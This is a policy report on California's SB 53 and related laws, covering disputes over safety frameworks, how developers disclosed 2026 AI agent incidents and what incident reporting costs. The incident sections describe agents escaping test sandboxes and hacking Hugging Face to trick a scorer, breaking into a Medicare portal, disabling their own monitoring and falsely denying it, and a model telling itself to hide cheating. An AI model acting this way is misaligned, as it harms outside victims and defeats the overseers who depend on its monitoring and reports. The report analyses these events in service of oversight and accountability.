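### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

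According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, but only the Attorney General can sue. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card it published with the model.

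The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the new model lacked this ability, because the company's previous, weaker model already led public tests of autonomous work. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have rewritten it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be defensible, but its evidence was thin. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The timing is also awkward, because a promise does little to constrain a company that can decide what it means on the day it releases a model.

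The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but that suit concerned cyberattacks by its agents. The main legal question, what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, is therefore still open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted this uncertainty before the law took effect. Holding companies to their own frameworks also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, which gives their lawyers a reason to avoid numbers.

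### A legal document and a voluntary one

Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legal obligations from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is its legal document, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary. OpenAI has made the same split between its Frontier Governance Framework and its older Preparedness Framework.

A reasonable argument for this is that companies are still learning how to test for these dangers and may write bolder policies if a failed experiment doesn't lead to a fine. With a single document, they would be tempted to promise only what they were certain to deliver.

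But the split makes it harder to enforce the commitments that made the law attractive. The Midas Project's complaint relied on a specific rule in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now designates a different document as its framework under SB 53, and the section on safety measures promises "appropriate" measures without tying any particular safeguard to a particular cyber tier. A watchdog would find it much harder to base the same complaint on that text. The law still bans misleading statements, but proving that a statement is misleading is harder than showing that a developer broke a specific rule.

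In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. Two months later it published version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. It explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made on its own, but Zhu found 27 changes that the explanation did not mention. One removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its security-audit commitments into a compliance document without telling readers where they had gone.

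### System cards as transparency reports

SB 53 accepts a system card as the transparency report, so the leading companies could keep publishing the cards they already wrote instead of preparing a second document. Anthropic described its system cards as an existing practice that the law had made mandatory. When OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, it pointed to the system card as the public record of its testing. Reusing the cards saves a modest amount of work, since the testing itself takes most of the effort, and it doesn't help developers that published little before.

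The law firm ZwillGen warned that companies might have to make existing cards and safety policies more specific, and that misleading statements in them could now lead to civil liability. Cautious companies would have lawyers review each card before release, which could make the cards more accurate or blander.

OpenAI's arrangement is harder to follow. In its framework, OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, and says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting. But Model Reports go to the AI Office, while California's report must be public. Unless OpenAI publishes the Model Report, its system card must contain everything California requires. A reader checking compliance would have to find the required items in a long technical document, in whatever order the company chose.

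### Doing less than the law requires, and more

xAI may have fallen short of SB 53 more clearly than OpenAI did. Its June 2026 framework changed 44 commitments and weakened 24 of them, and Zhu found no changelog, post or statement explaining why. The law requires a published justification within 30 days, a duty that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the company's own wording. There are two possible defences. SB 53 does not define a material modification, and xAI could have given its reasons somewhere Zhu did not find. As a signatory to the safety chapter of the EU Code, xAI also has to give the AI Office a changelog with each update, but a private one would not satisfy California.

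Microsoft's revision is an example of minimal compliance. The company used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and wrote in its changelog that the purpose was "to align with regulatory obligations". Both California and the EU Code require a yearly review, so Microsoft lowered its commitment to the legal minimum. Legislators who copy good industry practices into law usually hope to make those practices the minimum.

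OpenAI's new framework appears, on paper, to comply fully with SB 53. It covers the main subjects the law lists, from risk thresholds and security to incident response, and it commits the company to a yearly review and to publishing a changelog within 30 days of a material update. But much of the detail is optional, such as the provision that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts.

Anthropic has gone furthest beyond what the laws require, publishing marked-up copies of five of the eight revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision. It has also removed the first three versions of its compliance framework from its website, so readers can no longer check its summary of the changes against the old text.

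### What only officials can see

Companies have publicly described how they prepare EU Model Reports, but the reports' contents are not public. Under OpenAI's framework, which gives a fairly full account of the process, the company will revise a report if a serious incident, further training or a new use undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. It will also consider updating the reports for its most capable models every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

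The AI Office is better placed than outside researchers to repeat Zhu's comparison. Signatories to the Code must send the Office each framework update within five business days, so it could make the comparison for all of them without new powers.

Even less is publicly known about California's quarterly summaries. In early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) offered only contact details for reports because its filing system was not ready, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It has since opened a confidential portal for both incident reports and summaries, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page explains how to file but does not give the number of companies that have done so.

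Even a count of filings would be hard to interpret, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a developer that made no new assessment could argue that it had nothing to send. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on what such reports should contain and proposes four headings: what the model can do, how staff use it, which safeguards apply and who is responsible. Without similar guidance from the state, a 40-page summary and a one-paragraph summary might both comply.

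California's first aggregate reports, due in 2027, will fill only part of this gap. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about critical safety incidents. The Attorney General will do the same for whistleblowers' disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The act does not require either report to cover the quarterly summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies sent them or how good they were.

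Outsiders also cannot always tell which developers should be filing. California has no register of frontier developers like the one New York is setting up, and the computing threshold depends on figures that companies often keep secret. The California Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company.

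In November 2026, Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended that California set its own transparency standards and require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The computing disclosure would provide a number, which most of the published frameworks lack, about work that companies now describe only in confidence.

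## How did developers report the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that their AI models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The companies often reported these incidents weeks or months late, in blog posts and emails that no law clearly required. SB 53 was in force throughout, but it probably did not cover most of the cases because nobody was killed or injured.

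Two of the incidents left enough of a record to show who knew what, and when.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September 10.

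Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Period | Dates | Length | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
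| Internal record to email | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | September 10 to 11 | About 36 hours | Services Australia |
| First reading to notice for senior officials | September 11 to 19 | About 8 days | Services Australia |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. The first 54 were mainly a failure of detection. OpenAI's security team found the break-in through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so for much of that time the company probably didn't know it had anything to report. A shorter legal deadline would not have helped, because the deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident.

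The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have needed some time to confirm the finding while it checked a huge number of other runs, but in August it could probably have given Australia the information required on California's incident form. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, that form requires little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

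OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". OpenAI did disclose that its model had run instructions on the server, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. It offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

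The choice of inbox is consistent with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), under which the company generally follows the recipient's own procedure for reporting software flaws. This approach makes sense when a researcher notices a weakness in someone else's software, but it is poorly suited to cases where the company's own agent has already used the weakness to break in. The policy also allows OpenAI to use other channels, including government bodies that handle security vulnerabilities.

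Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). His government set up a taskforce to investigate, including whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI replied that it had notified the affected organizations and was giving them technical information.

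The government's own delay was shorter, at nine days, but still significant. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but staff read the public inbox in a "daily sweep". They found the email on a Friday afternoon, began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only after nine days. That was slow for notice of an actual break-in, though it would have been understandable for a tip about a possible flaw.

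### Hugging Face

OpenAI had its first warning almost eight weeks before it knew its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By May 26, models under test had found a way onto the open internet, and an internal team noticed, according to Metz and Stone's coverage of OpenAI's later report. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

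The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It also reports that an internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence of its agents' involvement the next day, and that OpenAI went public on July 21.

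OpenAI disclosed the incident within about a day of learning that it was responsible, but it took much longer to find that out. Under a law whose reporting deadline runs from discovery, the 55 days between May 26 and July 20 might not count. In May the company had reason to believe that its models had escaped a test environment, but not yet that they had attacked anyone.

The first account was also incomplete. In its July 21 post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to obtain test solutions and that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The post did not mention the warnings in May and June. The August report showed that the decisive alert had come from other activity on OpenAI's systems, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

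Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, corrected the explanation of the agents' motive. In a 91-page analysis published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, they concluded that the agents could already generate answers to the test and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction because it commissioned the analysis and supplied about 1,300 transcripts.

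But OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. So the public account of the missed warnings, the part that matters most for judging the company's conduct, comes from OpenAI's own report. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. The report left out the exact instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents and, unlike the post-mortem Hugging Face published in July, contained no code.

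After the breach, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Incidents that came out through other people

Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and that company officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the story only afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

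The agents had written about 18,000 posts on the wiki. OpenAI said it had treated this as misalignment (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) rather than as a security incident, and that it resembled behaviour the company had already described publicly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found some merit in OpenAI's position. The EU Code sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, and agents posting on a disused wiki is not clearly either.

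OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

Anthropic started looking for similar cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, when staff found transcripts that suggested a problem. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic's ordinary checks had missed them for about three months.

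Anthropic made a second disclosure on October 9, reporting in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website's operators marked it as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. Police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. Police have a practical reason to want to know quickly, since a more convincing false tip could send detectives after an innocent person.

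These examples suggest that developers acknowledge incidents fastest when someone else has already made them public. The evidence is lopsided, though, because outsiders can't see undisclosed cases. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported some incidents that might otherwise have stayed secret, including the Medicare break-in.

### How OpenAI classifies its incidents

OpenAI now has two separate processes, and an incident's classification affects who hears about it.

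The first process covers legal duties. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes separate internal plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. Staff assess how serious an event is, investigate it and check whether any law requires a report. The framework lists ways the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees and "notification from regulators or the press". Some of the 2026 cases reached the public through regulators or the press.

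The second process is voluntary. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, covers unexpected or concerning behaviour whether or not a law applies. Before then, the company had often waited to publish until it had several examples, or had included them in a system card, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

Under the new process any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams decide what happens to it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

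- Cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI says it will publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, which it says it will publish within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation, which have no fixed deadline. These are generally complex and involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes a larger investigation, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who want a case published can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers refuse.

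The tracks set the firmest deadlines for the incidents that matter least to outsiders. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case would probably have gone there too, since it involved a foreign government. It makes sense to delay publication in such cases because details of an unrepaired flaw could help other attackers, but that isn't a reason to delay a private warning to the victim.

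OpenAI released six reports with the framework. One described an unreleased model that had inserted instructions into its own working summaries, telling itself to ignore OpenAI's messages and hide its cheating. In another, a model could not find some earnings figures, so it made them up. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before publication.

Each of OpenAI's reports covers what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour. That is more than most companies publish about their failures. But OpenAI said the first six reports did not include every known case or reflect the full range or severity of those cases, and should not be used to measure how often misalignment occurs.

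### Twenty-seven incidents or more than 80?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by then but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the higher figure does not mean 80 attacks succeeded.

The state's complaint describes that figure as the number of times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, while Bonta's office has spoken of at least 80 "cyber incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself supplied these cases and that nobody has independently confirmed them as cyberattacks.

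If the numbers are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. Some of the rest may still have been under investigation. The two counts may also be in different units, since one of OpenAI's September reports covered file uploads in both October and January. OpenAI had never claimed that its public list was complete, but it could have published the total without revealing any details, so that readers knew how much was missing.

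The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of letting its agents access other organizations' systems without permission. It alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and accessed an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened.

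Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office also said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new disclosure framework, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

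The state sued for public nuisance and under its Unfair Competition Law. It wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, though it could count violations differently. An order changing OpenAI's practices would matter far more to the company than that sum. Much of the state's case relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, so other developers may become less willing to disclose voluntarily.

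### Did SB 53 require a report?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident can be ruled out for all these cases. The weight-theft and loss-of-control categories require a death or injury, and no one has reported one. The catastrophic-risk category covers autonomous cyberattacks like the one at Hugging Face, but no one has reported harm near its thresholds of 50 people or a billion dollars. Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content other than five datasets.

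The remaining category, deception, doesn't require an injury. It does require materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. The answers below are judgements based on public accounts, and a court might disagree.

| Case | Did the model deceive its developer? | Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk? | Was a report owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
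| Medicare portal | No public sign of it | Hard to show | Probably not |
| Hugging Face | Partly; agents altered logs and tried to avoid automated checks | Strong argument that it did | Arguably |
| German wiki | No public sign of it | Hard to show | Probably not |
| Philadelphia police tip | No; the false tip went to the police | No | No |
| Agents that weakened monitoring | One falsely denied what it had done | Disputable | Arguably, for that agent |
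| Altered working summaries | Yes; the model told itself to hide cheating | Unclear | Arguably |

OpenAI's best defence in the Hugging Face case is that the agents were mostly trying to fool a test scorer, although according to METR and Redwood they also tried to avoid OpenAI's automated security checks. OpenAI could also argue that the event happened during an evaluation, but the exception probably doesn't apply because that evaluation measured hacking ability and was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. If a report was owed and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the California deadline was August 4.

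In the EU, where Herbosch considered the attack reportable, the Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on July 25.

In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as Bonta noted in the lawsuit. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

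These events happened in ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. It is less clear whether they involved deception. An agent that switches off a monitor because it misreads an instruction has done something dangerous but has not necessarily deceived anyone. The false denial looks more like deception, but SB 53 covers deception used *to subvert* controls, and this agent had already weakened the monitoring when it made the denial. A regulator could reply that the denial helped conceal the change and keep the monitoring weak.

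The two sides could also disagree about risk. Developers rely on monitoring to catch other failures, so a model that disables it and then gives a false account has undermined more than one safeguard. But OpenAI did find out, and nobody has reported any harm. The act has no baseline to settle the point, so a cautious company would file a report, since it would be confidential and the company could amend it later.

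OpenAI may have done that, and outsiders could not tell. Even if these events were not reportable incidents, they belong in the company's confidential summaries of risk from internal use. SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to address the risk of models "circumventing oversight mechanisms."

Another limit of SB 53 is that its incident duty applies only to models trained above the computing threshold. The Philadelphia case involved Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of small models. If Haiku 4.5 is below the threshold, SB 53 would only encourage a report, even if the tip had led to someone's death.

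Under the summer 2025 version of SB 53, which did not require materially increased risk, the case for treating the altered summaries and the false denial as reportable would have been much stronger. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified too, because that version counted property damage and the act defines property to include intangible property. The Medicare break-in might still have been exempt, because the agent seems to have done little damage to the portal.

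### What California and Australia propose

California's government published recommendations for stronger AI laws on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they would expand safety incident reporting, require companies to have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 53's current definitions stay in place unless legislators change them.

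The wider definition would matter more than a shorter deadline. SB 53 already sets a 15-day limit, but it probably didn't apply to the Medicare break-in in Australia, which probably wasn't a critical safety incident. If the definition had included unauthorized access to another organization's systems, the existing limit would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. New York's 72-hour limit would have required one by August 15, assuming that OpenAI's internal record established a reasonable belief.

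But a report to California would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. SB 53 allows officials to share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. OpenAI's September proposal that developers promptly notify any organization their models break into would fill that gap, and California could adopt it alongside the wider definition.

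Australia's planned 2027 law would require companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. If "immediately" were counted from the company's internal record, the law would probably have removed most of OpenAI's 29-day delay after August 12, but it would not have made OpenAI find the break-in any sooner. The government also needs to give companies a channel that someone watches around the clock, or an immediate report could again wait 36 hours in an inbox.

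"Misaligned behaviour" is a broad category. One of OpenAI's September reports described a model uploading a file to the internet so that it could cite the file in an answer about the size of lakes. If developers had to report every event like that immediately, Australian officials could receive far more reports than they could read. A narrower rule could require immediate notice when an AI system enters someone else's computers without permission or disables its developer's monitoring outside a test. Companies can usually establish those facts from their logs without first deciding whether the risk of a catastrophe has increased.

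## What does reporting cost, and can one report serve several authorities?

Writing the report is probably one of the cheapest parts of complying with a reporting law. The US government estimated that it accounts for about 5% of the cost to industry of a rule on cyberattacks. Learning the rule and storing evidence cost much more, and the estimate leaves out investigations and lawsuits.

For the few companies that the AI laws cover, paperwork on this scale costs very little relative to revenue. The complaint that companies have to report the same incident to several authorities is more serious, because some deadlines fall in the first days, when the same staff are trying to stop the harm. Lawmakers have proposed several ways to let one report serve more than one authority, but there is little evidence yet that any of them saves effort.

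### The four costs of a report

Reporting costs a company money before anything goes wrong, because its lawyers have to find out whether a law applies and what it requires. When an incident happens, engineers have to detect and investigate it, then staff write the report and lawyers review it. After filing, the company may face questions from the regulator, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

The most detailed official figures on reporting costs come from the rule that will implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The rule will require organizations in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) proposed the rule, it estimated the cost to industry at $1.44 billion through 2033.

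| Cost | Total, in millions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule | $1,055.5 | 13 hours for each of 316,244 covered organizations; about 17 minutes for each of 12.9 million others |
| Preserving records | $306.1 | 6 hours of staff time per report, and $1,000 a year for cloud storage over two years |
| Writing reports | $79.1 | 3 hours for a first report, 7.5 hours for a later update |
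| Calling the help desk | $3.6 | One ten-minute call per report |
| Responding to enforcement | $0.2 | 100 information requests, five subpoenas and one appeal a year |

About 30% of the total, $432 million, comes from organizations finding out that the rule doesn't apply to them. The AI laws mostly avoid this cost, since few companies could be unsure whether they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

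CISA estimates that an organization filing one report and one update would spend about $4,700, including $2,000 on cloud storage and only $259 on the three hours needed for the first report. The update takes more than twice as long as the first report, so letting companies file early and add details later doesn't necessarily reduce the total work.

CISA counted the time needed to gather information for the form but reasonably left out the cost of investigating the attack, since most organizations would investigate a serious attack anyway. It also left out the costs of lawsuits and lost customers.

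OpenAI's review of billions of agent runs and California's lawsuit against the company show that both omissions matter more for AI. But the state laws don't require such reviews, so it is hard to say how much of the reviews' cost to attribute to reporting.

CISA's total is also very uncertain. The agency assumed that 5% of covered organizations would report an incident each year and tested rates of 2% and 10%. Its estimates of the cost to industry ranged from $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion. It said it could not predict how many organizations not covered by the rule would read it.

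Nobody can check the forecast yet because the rule is not in force. CISA sent a final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, after missing its September target, and the review was still open on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

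### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting for companies that used more than 10^26 operations to train an AI model, the threshold the states later adopted, or that owned very large computing clusters. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described them as "well-resourced technology companies".

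The department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or two months of one person's work. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, about half a full-time job. The notice did not explain how the department reached its estimate, though officials had some experience to draw on from a mandatory survey they had sent to AI developers that January.

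Each quarter, a company would have emailed the department a list of large training runs and computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 to complete an inadequate answer and seven to clarify one.

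This is more demanding than California's quarterly summary, which covers only assessments of risk from internal use. The government would also have learned about a model before training began.

Two think tanks gave the proposal a mixed reception. Omaar (2024) wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, that a computing threshold might miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. According to TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation said the department was acting within its mandate to collect data on the AI industry. But he thought the government should examine what access hostile actors had to all AI models, including foreign ones.

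Omaar's point about missed models is the stronger one. Very few open-source projects could afford a training run above the threshold, and the rule would have required nothing from projects below it.

The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and the proposal lapsed. Developers and officials therefore never found out whether 5,000 hours was realistic.

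### What the AI laws might cost a developer

No comparable official estimate seems to exist for SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU Code of Practice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", but that describes what the law demands and is not a cost estimate.

The Commerce figure allows a rough estimate. If a developer spends 333 hours a year on reports at $500 an hour, almost six times the rate CISA assumed for people filling in its forms, it pays about $167,000. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier state duties, that is 0.03% of revenue. Even if that company had to do all 5,000 hours itself, the cost would be $2.5 million, or 0.5% of revenue.

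These figures cover only paperwork. Testing models for dangerous capabilities, monitoring agents and paying for the independent audits that Illinois will require could each cost far more. Companies that already test and monitor their models would pay much of that expense even without a reporting law.

Reporting looks like a heavier burden for a start-up with a powerful model and little revenue. It would owe fewer reports than a large developer, but it may lack lawyers who know the rules, so its engineers are more likely to have to spend time on the reports.

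### How many reports can one cyberattack require?

In cybersecurity, agencies wrote reporting rules separately for years. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Seven more were on the way and agencies were considering another five, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. DHS had input from the leaders of 33 departments and agencies, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2023), in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*.

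Deadlines for reporting cyber incidents ranged from one hour to 60 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Agencies also differed on what counted as an incident and how to submit a report. DHS made eight recommendations, including shared definitions and deadlines, a model form and a single web portal.

The duplication persists. In *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 48 regulations from 27 agencies that require cyber-incident reports. This doesn't prove that the number has grown since 2023, because the two agencies counted differently.

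No company is subject to all 48 regulations. The financial sector has the most, with 15 from eight agencies, and CIRCIA may add another. GAO calls the requirements only "potentially" duplicative because two rules in the same sector may cover different firms or events.

Industry representatives on GAO's panels complained mostly about time. Several said that reporting to multiple agencies left them less time to respond to incidents or improve their security. They have an interest in lighter rules, and GAO did not measure the hours lost, but the claim is plausible for reporting during an attack.

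### One AI incident, ten notices

AI developers could soon face a smaller version of the same problem. In a hypothetical case from March 2028, hospitals use emergency-triage software to decide which patients doctors see first. The software runs on a frontier model, and a separate company has sold it since January. The model begins to violate limits its developer set and moves urgent patients down the queue. The delays seriously injure patients in California, New York and Germany.

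At 9 a.m. on March 6, the developer, the software company and the German hospital all learn that the model was responsible. Some hospitals are still using the software, so more patients are in danger. The developer has signed the EU Code and offers the model in Illinois, although no hospital there uses the software.

| Due | Who files | Recipient | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | German hospital | The software company, then the German regulator | EU AI Act, duty on deployers |
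| March 7, 9 a.m. | Developer | A suitable public safety authority in California | SB 53, 24 hours |
| March 7, 9 a.m. | Developer | A suitable public safety authority in New York | RAISE Act, 24 hours |
| March 9, 9 a.m. | Developer | DIGIT, New York's AI office | RAISE Act, 72 hours |
| March 9, 9 a.m. | Developer | Illinois's emergency management agency | SB 315, 72 hours |
| March 9, 9 a.m. | Developer | Illinois's Attorney General | SB 315, 72 hours |
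| March 21 | Developer | California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, 15 days |
| March 21 | Developer | EU AI Office | Code of Practice, 15 days |
| March 21 at the latest | Software company | The German regulator | EU AI Act, Article 73 |

That makes ten notices, seven of them from the developer. The Illinois reports are probably due even though nobody was hurt there, because the duty seems to depend on the incident, not on where the victims live. If a patient in Germany died, the EU deadlines would move up to March 16.

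The state acts don't make clear whether a 24-hour notice to the police replaces the later report to the state office, so a cautious company would send both. The AI Act also requires developers to inform national authorities "as appropriate", which could add another notice. If the triage software counts as a medical device, the German injury report would generally fall under medical-device law instead. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also let the EU limit the Act's requirements where equivalent product-safety rules apply (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*).

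At CISA's rate of three hours per report, the developer's seven notices would take 21 hours and cost about $1,800. Even ten times that would be trivial for a large developer. New York's and California's forms require the same four items, so a developer that has finished the New York report has nearly finished the California one.

The developer has to do separate legal work on the German injuries because the EU defines a serious incident differently. But most of the pressure comes from timing, since five of the developer's seven notices are due within three days, while its engineers are still working out why the model misbehaved. The developer must also keep each new filing consistent with the earlier ones or explain any differences.

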